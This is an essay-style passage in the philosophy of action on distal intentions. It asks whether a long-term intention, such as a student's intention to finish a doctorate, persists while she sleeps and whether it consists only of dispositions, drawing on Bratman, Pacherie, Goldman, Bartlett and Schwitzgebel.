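# Distal Intentions and Long-Term Goals as Standing Dispositions

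## Intentions for the near and the distant future

An intention is the state of mind of someone who has settled on doing something. Some intentions are about the present moment, and others are about next week or a date years away. The long-range ones puzzle philosophers of action, who study what it is to act and to act for reasons, because people hold them for years but rarely think about them.

Ana, a student, intends to finish a doctorate in four years. This is true even at three in the morning, when she is asleep. What about her at that moment makes it true? She is not thinking about the thesis. She decided to enrol months ago and will not finish the thesis for years, so neither event is a fact about how she is now. Her dream cannot be what makes it true either, because her brother, who has no academic plans, might be having the same one.

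### Distal and proximal intentions

Ana has a distal intention, which is an intention to do something later. A proximal intention is an intention to do something now, such as the one she will have tomorrow when she reaches for the alarm clock. The terms come from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Others write of "future-directed" and "present-directed" intentions, or of "prior intentions" and "intentions in action". Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, preferred Mele's terms because the others can suggest that the two kinds of intention differ only in timing, and that a distal intention has no further role once the action starts.

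There is no sharp border between intentions for the near future and intentions for the distant future. Bratman (1984) observes in *Two Faces of Intention* that even an intention to start the car now is an intention to do something that extends a little into the future. When Ana sits down to read a long paper from beginning to end, her intention covers both that moment and the next two hours.

A person can also have a distal intention without having acted on it yet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book. Donald Davidson at first explained intentions entirely through the actions people perform and the wants and beliefs behind them. He changed his mind because of cases like this one, known as pure intending, where there is no action yet through which to explain the intention. Most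 philosophers now accept that intending is a state of mind in its own right, though some still disagree.

### Neighbouring notions

Desire is the state most similar to intention. Bratman points out that he can rationally want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both. If he intended to do both, knowing this, he would be making a mistake. Desire, unlike intention, also leaves open whether to act. Ana may badly want to answer a rude email in kind and still be deciding whether to do it. She lacks what is usually called commitment. An agent who intends to do something has settled whether to do it and does not reopen the question without reason.

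Intentions also differ from predictions, though people use the same words for both. *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* gives the example "I am going to fail this exam", which is a prediction when said by a student who has not studied, but expresses an intention when said by a student who means to hand in a blank sheet. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, distinguished the two by the justification a speaker would give. The first student would cite evidence that she will fail, and the second would give a reason for failing. The contrast may be less clear than this suggests, since many philosophers hold that intending to do something includes believing that one will do it, and "I intend to do it, but I might not" sounds odd. But intending must involve more than belief, because Ana's brother may be quite sure that she will finish without intending that she do so.

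People can wish for things they cannot intend. Ana can wish that she had started her doctorate five years earlier, but she cannot intend it, because nobody can now bring it about.

Goals are harder to separate from intentions, and philosophers disagree about whether they are distinct. A goal is an outcome an agent aims at; a long-term goal is one the agent aims at over weeks or years and cannot reach by any single action available now. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, trying in each to hit a target with a missile. He knows the games are linked so that nobody can hit both targets. But each target is hard to hit and there is a reward for either, so it makes sense to try for both. He therefore aims at each target. If he also intended to hit each, his intentions would conflict with what he knows and he would be irrational, but he is not. Bratman concludes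 that one can aim at something without intending it. Hugh McCann objected that this introduces more kinds of intention-like states than we need. One could say instead that the player does intend both, and that the demand for consistency, though usually a good one, can be set aside when there is enough to gain. The disagreement depends on whether that demand has exceptions. Ana's case is the same either way, since she both aims at the doctorate and has settled on it.

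Finally, "plan" can mean either a recipe for doing something or a plan that an agent has adopted, a distinction Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) draw in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*. Only adopted plans involve intentions. For example, a doctoral student who is about to drop out of Ana's department may know its four-year timetable by heart without intending to follow it.

### What intentions do: Bratman's planning theory

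In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons why people form distal intentions instead of leaving every decision until the moment of action. First, deliberation takes time and effort, which are often scarce at that moment, so it helps to do some of the thinking beforehand. Second, people need to coordinate, both with others and with themselves at other times. His planning theory explains what an intention is by describing the roles it plays in meeting these needs. There are four main roles, and Ana's coming week can illustrate all of them.

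On Monday Ana passes the notice about the grant on the noticeboard. Her money runs out after the second year, and because she intends to finish, she has to solve that problem. Prior intentions pose problems about means in this way. Bratman gives the example of intending to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening, which leaves him to work out how to get from the hotel to the airport. Plans are typically partial, in that people fix the end first and fill in the means as the time approaches. The notice matters to Ana because a grant would fill a gap in her plan, whereas her brother might have no use for it.

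On Tuesday a friend offers Ana a place on a boat that will be at sea for a year, far from any library. She would love to go, but the trip would keep her from finishing her thesis on time, so she turns it down without weighing the two against each other. Bratman says that intentions provide a "filter of admissibility", which removes options that do not fit with what the agent already intends before deliberation starts. The filter can still leave more than one option open. Ferrero (2016), in *Pro-Tempore Disjunctive Intentions*, describes a traveller who has settled on going either to a conference in Italy or to a festival in Austria at the same time, and who prepares for both until it becomes clear which is better. The traveller has a single coherent intention that leaves a choice for later. Ana could do the same with two thesis topics for a few months.

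On Wednesday Ana learns that rents near the university have gone up again, which slightly weakens her case for staying. She does not reconsider the whole decision, and on Bratman's account this resistance to reconsideration is a defining feature of intention. The resistance has limits, and if Ana came to believe that she could not finish, she would have to think again. Other cases fall in between. Suppose a man has decided to go to the theatre and finds at the door that tickets cost more than he expected. If he stopped to reconsider, he might choose the concert down the road. But reconsidering could disrupt other plans that depend on this one, and the gain may not be worth the disruption. He can then be reasonable in going in, even though he would reasonably have changed his mind if he had reconsidered. People usually don't calculate any of this. They reconsider out of habit, and the habits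 are good ones if they serve the person well over the long run. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, also insists on distinguishing between reconsidering a decision and changing it. Ana might spend an evening reconsidering the doctorate and reach the same decision.

An agent has decided by Friday to apply for a grant and to send the form at noon. When she sees that it is noon, she sends it, or at least tries to. Intentions control conduct in that an agent normally acts on them when she sees that the time has come. A desire to send the form, by contrast, would have been one consideration among several.

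The argument from limited time applies to any agent, human or not, that needs time to think. Bratman and colleagues contrast such an agent with an idealized one that could work out at every instant which available action has the best expected result, and so would not need settled plans. The longer a real agent deliberates, the more likely it is that the world will change in the meantime and invalidate its starting assumptions. Settled plans reduce the number of questions the agent has to consider. They have to be fairly stable to do this, but an agent that never reconsidered its plans would miss problems and opportunities. No general rule determines the right balance, which depends on how fast things change and how serious a mistake would be. Programmers later built belief-desire-intention programs around the same idea.

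Philosophers have argued most over the norms in Bratman's theory, such as the requirement that a person's intentions be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. Some hold that there are no such special requirements, only ordinary reasons for acting. Even if they are right, Ana's intention can still serve its four functions. The theory describes regularities as well as norms, and only the regularities bear on the question about the sleeping Ana.

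### From the doctorate to the hand

Pacherie proposes a model with three levels of intention (distal, proximal and motor) to explain how an intention about the next four years leads to a hand movement on a Monday morning.

Ana's distal intention represents its goal in concepts and leaves almost everything about the execution open. More specific distal intentions sit below it. *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie, 2019), which updated the model, gives the example of someone who intends to attend a conference and so forms intentions to arrange travel, book a room and pay the fee. In the same way, Ana intends to find money for her third year and, once she has seen the notice, to apply for this grant. Paper strips with the address of the grant office hang at the foot of the notice, and she now forms a proximal intention to tear one off. This intention takes over part of her plan and ties it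 to the particular strip she sees, here and now. It sets off a motor intention, which fixes the path of the arm, the opening of the fingers and the force of the pinch. Motor intentions are sensitive to the purpose of a movement as well as to its target, so people grasp a cup differently when they intend to drink from it than when they intend to turn it upside down.

The higher levels of intention stay active when the lower ones start. Suppose that, with her fingers already on the strip, Ana reads in the small print that grant holders must leave their degree programme, and she lets go. Her distal intention stopped her, although her hand and her proximal intention were both working properly. In Pacherie's model, the distal intention keeps the whole action in line with the agent's reasons for it. Mylopoulos and Pacherie present this continued role as a departure from Bratman. As they read him,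 the future-directed intention gives way to a present-directed one when the time comes to act.

The best evidence for a separate motor level comes from very fast movements. Pacherie cites an experiment by Rossetti and co-workers in which people pointed at a green target. They were told to follow the target if it jumped, but to stop if it changed colour, even if it had also jumped. When it did both, there was a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds in which they corrected their aim mid-movement and pointed at the new position, against the instruction. So the motor level has some independence from what the person means to do. Brozzo questions whether motor intentions deserve the name, since they are not fully open to consciousness and do not combine with a person's beliefs and desires as intentions should. Mylopoulos and Pacherie concede much of this, but reply that the levels above normally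 keep the motor level consistent with the rest. The choice of label matters little here. The experiment cannot show anything about the top level, where the time scale is years. Pacherie writes that the agent must keep a distal intention "alive in prospective memory" until the time comes, but how the agent does this still needs to be explained.

### Dispositions, and two claims about Ana

Many philosophers look for the explanation in the notion of a disposition, a tendency to produce certain results under certain conditions. The stock example is fragility, the tendency of a glass to shatter when struck. *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (McKitrick, 1999) distinguishes a disposition's manifestation, trigger and basis. Here the manifestation is the shattering, the trigger is being struck, and the basis is the properties of the glass that cause it to shatter, presumably something in its molecular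 structure. To a first approximation, a glass is fragile if it would break if someone struck it, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists several kinds of counterexample. The example helps with Ana's case because a glass can sit in a cupboard for a century without breaking and still be fragile the whole time, even while nothing is happening to it.

A mental state is occurrent when it is going on or at work at the moment, though accounts differ on what this means. Ana's intention, for example, is occurrent while she fills in the grant form. A standing state is one that a person has while it is not occurrent. For example, Ana still believes that Lisbon is in Portugal while she is asleep.

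Two claims about distal intentions are easy to confuse. The persistence claim is that a distal intention exists even when it is not occurrent. If this is true, Ana still has her intention while she is asleep, rather than regaining it when she wakes. The constitution claim is stronger. It holds that having a distal intention consists only in having certain dispositions. Ana's would include tendencies to notice a grant when she needs money, to turn down the boat, to treat the question of the doctorate as settled, and to act when the time comes.

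Philosophers agree that intentions bring dispositions with them. Bratman writes that someone who has settled on an action will normally be "disposed not to reconsider" it, and *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed*, a reply to Mele, credits intentions with an array of functions or dispositions besides triggering action. Neither statement amounts to the constitution claim. A philosopher could accept persistence and reject constitution by holding that a stored representation of the goal, like a diary entry, lasts through the night and causes Ana's dispositions. It is hard to accept constitution and deny persistence, because that implies that Ana loses the relevant dispositions when she falls asleep.

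## What makes a mental state standing rather than occurrent

According to the persistence claim, Ana's intention exists even when it is not occurrent, so the claim's meaning depends on what "occurrent" means. Bartlett (2017), in *Occurrent states*, observes that philosophers often appeal to the distinction between occurrent and non-occurrent states but have never explained it in much detail. Most would agree that Ana's intention to finish her doctorate is standing while she sleeps. But there are at least four accounts of the distinction, and they differ on whether her intention is standing or occurrent when she is awake and thinking only about the chapter she is writing.

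### Latent wants and forgotten cheese

Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) made the contrast between dispositions and occurrences prominent in the philosophy of mind, and philosophers applied it to beliefs, intentions, moods and much else. William Alston drew a similar line between latent and aroused wants in a 1967 encyclopedia article on motives. A man who wants to be rich still wants it while watching a film, but the want is latent until something arouses it, such as an advertisement for a better job. Alvin Goldman's *A Theory of Human Action* (1970) made a similar distinction between "standing" and "occurrent" wants.

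In an example adapted from Goldman, Ana wants cheese for supper, but she walks past the shop thinking about footnotes and comes home without any. She never stopped wanting cheese, and would have said so if a friend had asked her outside the shop. Goldman's explanation is that a standing want leads to action only by becoming occurrent, and Ana's did not become occurrent as she passed the shop.

Goldman defines an occurrent want as a mental event or process in consciousness, and a standing want as a lasting disposition to have occurrent wants. This definition combines three ideas: occurrent wants are conscious, they manifest dispositions, and they happen, whereas standing wants last. If Ana had stopped at the cheese counter and felt a craving, all three would have been true of that craving. In other cases only one or two are true, and whether the state counts as occurrent then depends on which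 idea defines the distinction.

### Occurrent as conscious

On the simplest account, a mental state is occurrent if it is conscious and standing if it is not. Bartlett says this is one of two accounts that philosophers commonly take for granted. It works well for the cheese example, because Ana was not thinking about the cheese when she passed the shop.

Mele's *Motivation and Agency* (2003) handles one case badly. A boy's desire to hurt someone shapes what he says, although he is not conscious of the desire. On the consciousness account, his desire is standing, like Ana's want for cheese. But his desire is affecting his behavior and Ana's want is not affecting hers, and Goldman's distinction helped to explain that difference.

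A defender of the account could accept this result and say that some standing states affect behaviour. But the defender would then have to give up Goldman's claim that wants lead to action only by becoming occurrent, and would need another word for what the boy's desire has and the want for cheese lacks. It seems better to use "occurrent" for that, and to keep using "conscious" for conscious states.

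### Occurrent as the manifestation of a disposition

On the other common account, standing states are dispositions and occurrent states are their manifestations. Ana's standing want for cheese would then relate to her craving as a glass's fragility relates to its shattering. Bartlett rejects this account too, and two of his examples show what is wrong with it.

One counterexample to the claim that every manifestation of a disposition is occurrent involves gullibility, the disposition to believe what people say. Suppose a stranger tells a gullible man that the museum closes on Tuesdays, and he believes it. His new belief manifests his gullibility, so the claim implies that it is occurrent. But he still has the belief an hour later, when he is eating lunch and thinking about football. By then it is a standing belief, so a manifestation of a disposition can be a standing state.

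The account would handle the gullible man if it required an occurrent state to manifest a standing state of the same kind, but it would then exclude occurrent states that have no standing counterpart. An occurrent belief about the museum would meet the requirement by manifesting a standing belief about the museum. When Ana stubs her toe, however, her pain is occurrent even though there was no standing pain for it to manifest.

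Bartlett's other example, a fear of snakes, is a problem for the claim that only standing states are dispositions. Philosophers of emotion draw a distinction much like Goldman's, and Stout (2022), in *Dormant and Active Emotional States*, begins from George Pitcher's version of it. A hiker who has been afraid of snakes since childhood has a dormant fear for most of the year. When he sees a snake on the path, the fear becomes active, and he is disposed to jump if the snake moves, to shout if something brushes his ankle, and to turn back if the path narrows. Since his fear is occurrent while it disposes him to do these things, a state can be both occurrent and dispositional.

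Ryle thought that no state could be both a disposition and an occurrence. In *The Concept of Mind* he argued that many mental words describe what people tend to do, and he inferred that a skill, for example, is not a happening of any kind. Part of his evidence was grammatical: nobody says that a man knew something for two minutes, stopped, and started again after a rest. Alston replied in *Dispositions and Occurrences* (1971) that this inference confuses a claim about words with a claim about the things they refer to. People could once identify an electric current only by its causes and effects, such as a shock to the finger. The current could still have been a stream of tiny particles, even though their concept didn't include this. Similarly, "she is paying attention" might mean only that she would react in certain ways if certain things happened, but her attention might still be something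 going on in her.

Alston described how a short spell of attention can be an occurrence in the same sense as a flash of light, which is an occurrence even if it is perfectly steady while it lasts, because it is soon over. Attention to a longer task can be a process. A man building a bookcase with his mind on the job is ready at one stage to steady a board if it slips, and at another to correct the hammer if it lands crookedly. He gains and loses dispositions as he works, and this series of changes is a process even though each item in it is a disposition. Ana's concentration on her chapter could be like this.

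### Occurrent as internally active

Bartlett proposes that occurrent states are active states, where activity is internal to the state and consists of marked fluctuations in its neural properties. A volcano can be active without having erupted for years, because magma is still moving underneath it. A mental state could likewise be active without producing any thought or behaviour at the time.

The proposal avoids the earlier counterexamples because the boy's desire can be active without being conscious, the gullible man's belief can become inactive by lunchtime, and an active fear can also be a disposition. It also makes whether a state is occurrent a question for neuroscience.

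The difficulty is saying which fluctuations count. Neurons keep firing during sleep, so the basis of every mental state probably always fluctuates to some extent. Alston had imagined an extreme case for a different purpose. Suppose the basis of some disposition is a brain cycle that repeats every ten-thousandth of a second, while the reaction it makes possible takes a tenth of a second. The cycle is so fast that it does not matter when in the cycle the trigger arrives, so the disposition is stable although its basis never stops changing. Alston did not know whether any real disposition works like this. But if memories did, a belief someone had not thought about for twenty years would have a constantly changing basis, and Bartlett would need a reason for not calling it occurrent. He could count only fluctuations that affect the rest of the mind, but then it would be simpler to define occurrence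 by the state's effects on the rest of the mind.

### Occurrent as engaged with other states

A later reply to Bartlett defines a mental state as occurrent when it is functionally engaged, meaning that it is causally interacting with other mental states or with processes below the level of the person, such as the early processing of signals from the eyes. Otherwise the state is standing. On this account, the boy's desire is occurrent because it is affecting his choice of words, while Ana's desire for cheese is standing because it did not interact with her seeing the shop.

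Bartlett would call a state occurrent if it fluctuates a great deal but affects nothing else, while the engagement account would call it standing. If a state affects other states without changing at all, it is standing for Bartlett and occurrent on the engagement account.

Functionalists can accept the engagement account, which is one of its advantages. Functionalism is the view that a state counts as a belief or a pain because of its causal role, meaning what tends to cause it and what it tends to cause. Bartlett (2018), in *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States*, argues that occurrent states are processes and that a functional state, as philosophers usually conceive of it, cannot be a process. He concludes that functionalists can meet this challenge only if they stop defining mental states by purely abstract causal roles. But if occurrence is engagement, a functionalist can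 say that a state has its causal role all the time and is occurrent while it is carrying out that role. The account also distinguishes what a mind is doing from how it is made up, a distinction that matters to psychology.

This account has its own problem with intentions, because much of what intentions do is prevent things. Since Ana intends to finish, she does not spend her mornings wondering whether to leave and train as a nurse. If keeping that question from coming up counts as interacting with other states, her intention is engaged for most of her waking life. If it does not count, her intention is engaged only on particular occasions, as when her friend offers her the place on the boat. The account could allow for degrees of engagement, but it would still have to say whether this kind of prevention counts.

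### Ana asleep, writing and musing

The verdicts on Ana's distal intention in three situations are as follows. In the third, she is thinking about the degree and is aware that she has settled on finishing it.

| A state is occurrent when it is ... | Ana asleep | Ana writing, with no thought of the degree | Ana musing about the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| conscious | Standing | Standing | Occurrent |
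| the manifestation of a disposition | Standing | Standing, though her intention to write this sentence is occurrent | Standing, though her thoughts about the degree are occurrent |
| internally active | Probably standing | Depends on what her brain is doing | Probably occurrent |
| engaged with other states | Standing, unless it affects her sleep | Occurrent if it is guiding her work | Occurrent |

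The accounts nearly agree about Ana while she sleeps, so we can test the persistence claim on her case without first choosing between them. There may be exceptions. If she wakes at six without an alarm because she intends to finish a chapter that day, her intention may have been engaged shortly before she woke.

They disagree most about Ana at her desk. In Pacherie's model, the distal intention keeps guiding an action after it has started, which suggests that Ana's intention is engaged while she writes. But that depends on why she is writing. She may have come to enjoy the chapter so much that she would keep writing this morning even if she had given up on the degree. In that case the intention may have no effect, although her morning looks the same from the outside.

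On the manifestation account, her distal intention is standing in all three situations. If the intention is a disposition and only manifestations are occurrent, then the occurrent state is always some other state that the intention gives rise to. Goldman's definition has the same result for the cheese example, since the standing want and the craving are different wants. Anyone who thinks that a single intention is standing at night and occurrent in the morning has to reject the manifestation account.

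### Can a state be occurrent?

Steward (2018), in *Occurrent States*, doubts that any state can be occurrent. Philosophers usually explain states by contrasting them with events and processes, which occur. Someone can be halfway through a walk, which occurs, but not halfway through owning a bicycle, which is a state. Steward asks why an occurrent mental state wouldn't simply be an event or a process.

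Steward disputes Matthew Soteriou's claim that conscious experience involves occurrent states. Having a headache is a state, but a person is in it only while a sensation is going on, and we can describe the sensation only by saying what state the person is in. Soteriou thinks experience in general has this structure. He considers someone who is staring at an object when it vanishes. She is not aware of the scene both with and without the object at any one instant, so she can see it vanish only over a stretch of time. But philosophers usually assume that someone who is in a state for a minute is in it at every instant of that minute, and no state of that sort could include seeing the object vanish. Soteriou concludes that some states are of a different, occurrent kind. Steward thinks this conclusion is unnecessary. She argues that saying a state is the same throughout can mean several things,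 and that once we distinguish them, we can keep the main ideas of Soteriou's theory without occurrent states.

Brian O'Shaughnessy held that no experience is a state. He wrote that even when someone looks at a motionless scene, her experience is constantly renewed, whereas her knowledge that 9 and 5 make 14 just continues.

An intention to finish a doctorate seems more like that piece of knowledge than like a headache, so most of this dispute does not concern Ana. But Steward's question is a problem for anyone who combines Bartlett's view with the persistence claim. If occurrent states are processes, then Ana's intention is a state while she sleeps and a process while she thinks about the degree, and it is hard to see how it could be the same intention. The engagement account avoids this problem. On that account, an intention is occurrent simply when it is interacting with other things in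 the mind, and it can do so while remaining a state, just as a bridge does not turn into a process when a lorry drives over it.

### "Standing" does not mean "dispositional"

Many philosophers use "dispositional" simply to mean "not occurrent". The philosopher Palermos does this when he quotes Andy Clark and David Chalmers on Otto, a character they invented who writes in a notebook the sort of thing that another character, Inga, keeps in her memory. Clark and Chalmers wrote that the information in the notebook functions like an ordinary "non-occurrent" belief, and Palermos adds in brackets that this means a dispositional belief.

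Using "dispositional" in two senses is harmless in many contexts, but here it makes a bad argument look good. The argument is that Ana has her intention while she is asleep, so the intention is dispositional at that time, so it is a disposition. The middle step is true if "dispositional" means only that the intention is not occurrent. But the conclusion follows only if "dispositional" means that having the intention consists in tending to do certain things.

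Suppose, contrary to the constitution claim, that Ana's intention is a stored record of her goal, like an entry in a diary. While nothing is using the record, it can be standing on the consciousness, activity and engagement accounts without being a disposition. So showing that Ana has the intention while she sleeps does not settle whether it is such a record or a set of dispositions.

A state can also be a disposition without being standing, as in the case of the hiker's fear. So someone who accepts the constitution claim can still say that Ana's intention is occurrent when she turns down the boat.

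### Whether standing states are mental at all

Some philosophers would say that the sleeping Ana has no intention, because they think only occurrent states are truly mental. Brie Gertler discusses this view in *Overextending the Mind?* (2007), and the case of Otto shows why it might be attractive. Clark and Chalmers argued that if Otto's notebook does for him what memory does for Inga, then its contents are among his beliefs, and his mind extends beyond his skin. They added conditions to exclude books he merely happens to own. For example, the notebook must be reliably available to him. Many people still find the conclusion hard to believe. One way to avoid it is to deny that Inga's stored information is part of her mind either. Otto and Inga would then both have stored information, but they would have a belief only when they used it.

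If this is right, the persistence claim is false. At three in the morning, Ana has only the means of having an intention again when she wakes up. The other consequences depend on what "occurrent" means. On the consciousness account, she would also lose the intention whenever she became absorbed in her chapter, and the boy's desire to hurt would not be a mental state even while he was speaking. On the engagement account, the boy's desire would be a mental state, and so would Ana's intention while it was guiding her work.

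The view can explain why Ana gets up and goes to the library, because the stored information is there in the morning whether or not it was part of her mind overnight. It fits less well with how people talk. If her supervisor rang at three in the morning to ask whether she still intended to finish, and her brother answered "No, she's asleep", he would have misled the supervisor, because the right answer is "Yes". A defender has to say either that "Yes" is strictly false or that it is not about Ana's mind at that moment.

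## What it means to say that a distal intention is a disposition

If the right answer to the supervisor's question is "Yes", Ana intends to finish her doctorate even while she sleeps. The constitution claim is the further claim that her intending consists only in having certain dispositions. Its plausibility depends on which dispositions those are.

### One trigger and one manifestation

On the simplest account, a person who intends to do something later is disposed to do it when she sees that the time has come. Ana's intention to post a letter on Friday would be a tendency to post it once she realises that it is Friday. This disposition is single-track, because it has one kind of trigger and one kind of manifestation. *Perception is not all-purpose* sums up the usual picture, on which a distal intention leads to action only through a proximal one. If that picture is right, the account can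 treat the proximal intention as the manifestation.

The account may be adequate for the letter but not for the doctorate, because a student with only this disposition would ignore her thesis for four years and then, on the last day, try to submit it without having written it.

The single-track account also fails when the agent has nothing left to do. *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, a paper about intending what other people will do, describes a general who orders his troops to march south the next day. He is certain that they will obey, so by the afternoon he does not mean to do anything more. He still intends that they march south, and would say so if his lieutenant had trouble reading the order and came to check. It would also be irrational for him to decide to cut the troops' provisions if he believed that this would keep them from marching. If he merely hoped that they would march,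 that decision would not be irrational. On the single-track account, he lost his intention when he sent the order, because he was no longer disposed to do anything when the time came.

Another possibility is that some intentions consist entirely in a disposition to have occurrent intentions to do the same thing. *Folk psychology and proximal intentions* (Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary, 2021) quotes a definition by Mele that allows for this. The general's intention could be of this kind, since it would become occurrent when the lieutenant asked. But this account explains standing intentions in terms of occurrent ones, and it leaves open what it is to have an occurrent intention.

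### Many triggers and many manifestations

Ryle had already argued that believing something is a multi-track disposition, a tendency to do more than one kind of thing. His example, which *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* takes up, is the belief that the ice is dangerously thin. Someone who believes this readily tells others that the ice is thin and agrees when they say so, but also skates warily and shudders at the thought of falling in. A multi-track account of Ana's intention would include at least the following.

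| Trigger | Manifestation |
|---|---|
| She sees that a chapter is due today | She hands it in, or tries to |
| She finds a gap in her plan, such as a third year without money | She works out how to fill it and takes the steps she has worked out |
| Someone offers her a job that would leave no time for the thesis | She turns it down without reopening the question of the doctorate |
| A poster announces a visiting speaker on her topic | She notices it, although her brother walks past |
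| An aunt asks what she will be doing next year | She says that she will be working on her thesis |
| The archive she relies on closes for repairs | She is dismayed, and looks for another way to see the papers |

None of these manifestations is guaranteed. Ana may miss the poster because she has a headache, or keep quiet about the thesis because her aunt disapproves of it. What she does also depends on her other beliefs and desires, so a full description of any row would have to mention them. The multi-track account therefore does not translate talk about intentions into talk about behaviour alone. It also leaves open why these six tendencies amount to one intention rather than six separate facts about Ana.

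### The argument from functional role

*Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends* offers an answer, which is that such tendencies together do the work of an intention. The argument has four steps.

1. What makes a state an intention is its functional role.
2. So any state that plays this role realises an intention.
3. Being disposed in a certain cluster of ways towards an end plays this role.
4. So being disposed in those ways realises an intention.

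The paper assumes the first step, functionalism about intentions, and the second step follows from it. It takes the role of an intention mainly from Bratman's four functions, and from Mele's view that an intention also guides and monitors what the agent does.

This cluster of dispositions has three parts. The first is end stability, which means that the agent keeps the goal unless she gets a new reason to reconsider, and adjusts her behaviour by comparing her representation of the goal with how things stand. The second is end consistency, which applies Bratman's filter to further ends by ruling out those that conflict with the goal. The third is means-end coherence, a tendency to work out suitable means, to intend them, and to take them if she can. Means-end coherence does most to get the agent to act, and end stability keeps her from endlessly reconsidering whether to act.

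The paper concludes that a person can intend something that depends on other people. A man can have all three tendencies towards meeting his friends for beers on Friday while believing that he doesn't control whether they come, so he can intend that they all meet. Only the first four steps of the argument matter for Ana. They cover the first four rows of the table fairly well, but the cluster of tendencies does not include telling an aunt or being dismayed by a closed archive. If the argument is right, someone could intend to finish a doctorate without ever being disposed to say so or to feel anything about it.

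### Which premise to attack

A critic could reject the first premise, but that means giving up functionalism about intentions, a major concession for someone who objects only to dispositions. It would be better to dispute the third premise, and there are at least two ways to do that.

One view is that the role is incomplete. Lumer (2011), in *The Volitive and the Executive Function of Intentions*, argues that an intention must both control action and express what the agent wants on balance, drawing together her desires and judgements. He imagines creatures bred to serve masters. As soon as a master says "Do this!", they form a state that controls their behaviour, whatever they care about. On his account, these states are not intentions. Such a creature could still have the whole cluster of dispositions, because the cluster describes only what an agent will do from now on.

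The example is not decisive. A servant who works out how to carry out an order, and refuses to do anything that would get in the way, seems to intend to carry it out, even if the aim is not his own in some deeper sense. Lumer also defends his definition by arguing that it captures what is valuable about intentions, but a state could lack that value and still be an intention. In any case, Ana's intention came from her own deliberation.

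The other objection concerns what it means to "play" a role, and it seems stronger. If a building has a night watchman, he plays the role of guarding it. The building tends to stay locked because of his work, but that tendency is not the watchman. A critic can say that Ana's tendency to turn down jobs is also a result of her intention, and that the intention is whatever in her produces the tendency. Paterson (2018) notes in *Doxastic Dispositions* that many functionalists identify a belief with the occupant of a causal role, and that this has led philosophers to deny that dispositions alone make a state the belief it is. Paterson gives up functionalism in favor of a dispositional account. So on one common reading, the argument's first premise counts against its third.

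At most, the argument shows that the cluster is enough for an intention. A defender can reply that intending is just having the role filled, whatever fills it. Even on that view, something may fill the role, and the argument cannot rule out that it is a stored record of the goal. End stability even requires Ana to represent her goal when she checks her progress.

### Whether intentions must do more than trigger action

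The third premise also assumes that the role is rich, which is controversial for proximal intentions. In some neuroscience experiments, people flex a wrist whenever they feel like it, or press whichever of two buttons they like. Marcela Herdova argued in 2016 that they have no proximal intentions to make these movements, because whatever triggers the movements shares too few functions with clear cases of such intentions. Ann Bumpus had similarly argued in 2001 that spontaneous actions need no intention. Mele replied in 2019 that both require too much for something to count as a proximal intention, and that whether one is present is partly a question for neuroscience.

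Mele and colleagues then tested how people use the words. In one story, a student called Carlos presses an orange button because he feels like it. On a scale from 1 to 7, 197 people gave an average rating of 6.27 to the statement that he intended to press it when he did. In a second study, 231 people gave an average of 5.84 to the statement that he had an intention to do it right then. This is good evidence that ordinary speakers do not reserve "intention" for the results of planning. It is weaker evidence about spontaneous action because, as Mele and colleagues acknowledge, the story does not fully convey how spontaneous the actions in the experiments are meant to be. It also cannot show what was going on in anyone who actually pressed a button.

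Herdova replied in *On why proximal intentions need to remain snubbed* that even proximal intentions do more than trigger actions, and that other states can trigger some intentional actions. Ana's distal intention has more than one track whether or not Herdova is right. If she is, something like a multi-track account may hold for intentions of every kind. If Mele is right instead, the single-track account may be nearly true of Carlos, and the rest of the table describes what is special about planning ahead.

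### Pure dispositions, stored goals and simplified models

Philosophers who agree on the dispositions in the table can still disagree about how they relate to the intention. In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) defends the strongest view, that the intention is essentially just those dispositions. His examples of attitudes include intending to move to Hawaii. On his account, having an attitude mainly means matching a stereotype, the cluster of dispositions that ordinary people would regard as characteristic of that attitude. These include dispositions to feel and think as well as to act, so Ana's dismay at the closed archive counts towards her intention as much as her search for another archive does.

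A match can be partial. If Ana kept writing chapters but began to accept offers she could not combine with the degree, Schwitzgebel could say that she was in between intending to finish and not intending to. This helps describe people who are drifting. It fits less well with the idea that someone who intends has settled the question, since settling does not obviously come in degrees.

On the rival view, which Schwitzgebel regards as perhaps the dominant one, Ana has a stored representation of her goal, and her dispositions depend on it. He argues against the parallel view of belief by imagining Andi, whose brain contains a stored sentence meaning that giraffes are born six feet tall. If asked how tall newborn giraffes are, Andi would guess three feet at most, and she would be surprised if a zookeeper corrected her. She does not seem to believe the stored sentence. He also imagines aliens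 who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum and feel pleased afterwards. People would naturally say that the aliens value molybdenum more than gold, even without knowing how their minds store information.

Andi's case shows that a stored sentence is not enough. Defenders of stored representations can accept this, because they usually claim that the representation must also be in a position to guide thought and action, and Andi's is not. The aliens are a better case for Schwitzgebel. To resist it, defenders have to say that people would be guessing about the aliens' insides and could be wrong. The two sides can agree on everything Ana would do and what in her brain explains it, and still disagree about whether that explanation is part of what her intention is.

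Crane and Farkas take a third position in *Mental fact and mental fiction*. They think a person has a vast and untidy body of dispositions, which they call her Worldview, and that people ascribe beliefs, desires and intentions to make sense of it. These ascriptions work like scientific models that treat a planet's mass as evenly spread, where the planet is real but nothing has the even mass described. In their main example, two friends disagree about whether Maja, a doctor, wants to leave her country. Ali says she wants to stay despite her complaints, while Sofia says she wants to go but is anxious about uprooting her family. Crane and Farkas hold that both models may explain a good deal, and that there need not be a fact that makes only one of them right.

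They allow that some standing states probably exist, such as Maja's belief that her name is Maja, because her dispositions fit it closely. An intention to post a letter tomorrow might also fit a person's dispositions closely. An intention that spans four years has many more chances to fit badly, so "Ana intends to finish" may be a useful simplified model. The persistence claim would then be true of her only to the extent that her dispositions match the model.

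### Being ready to intend

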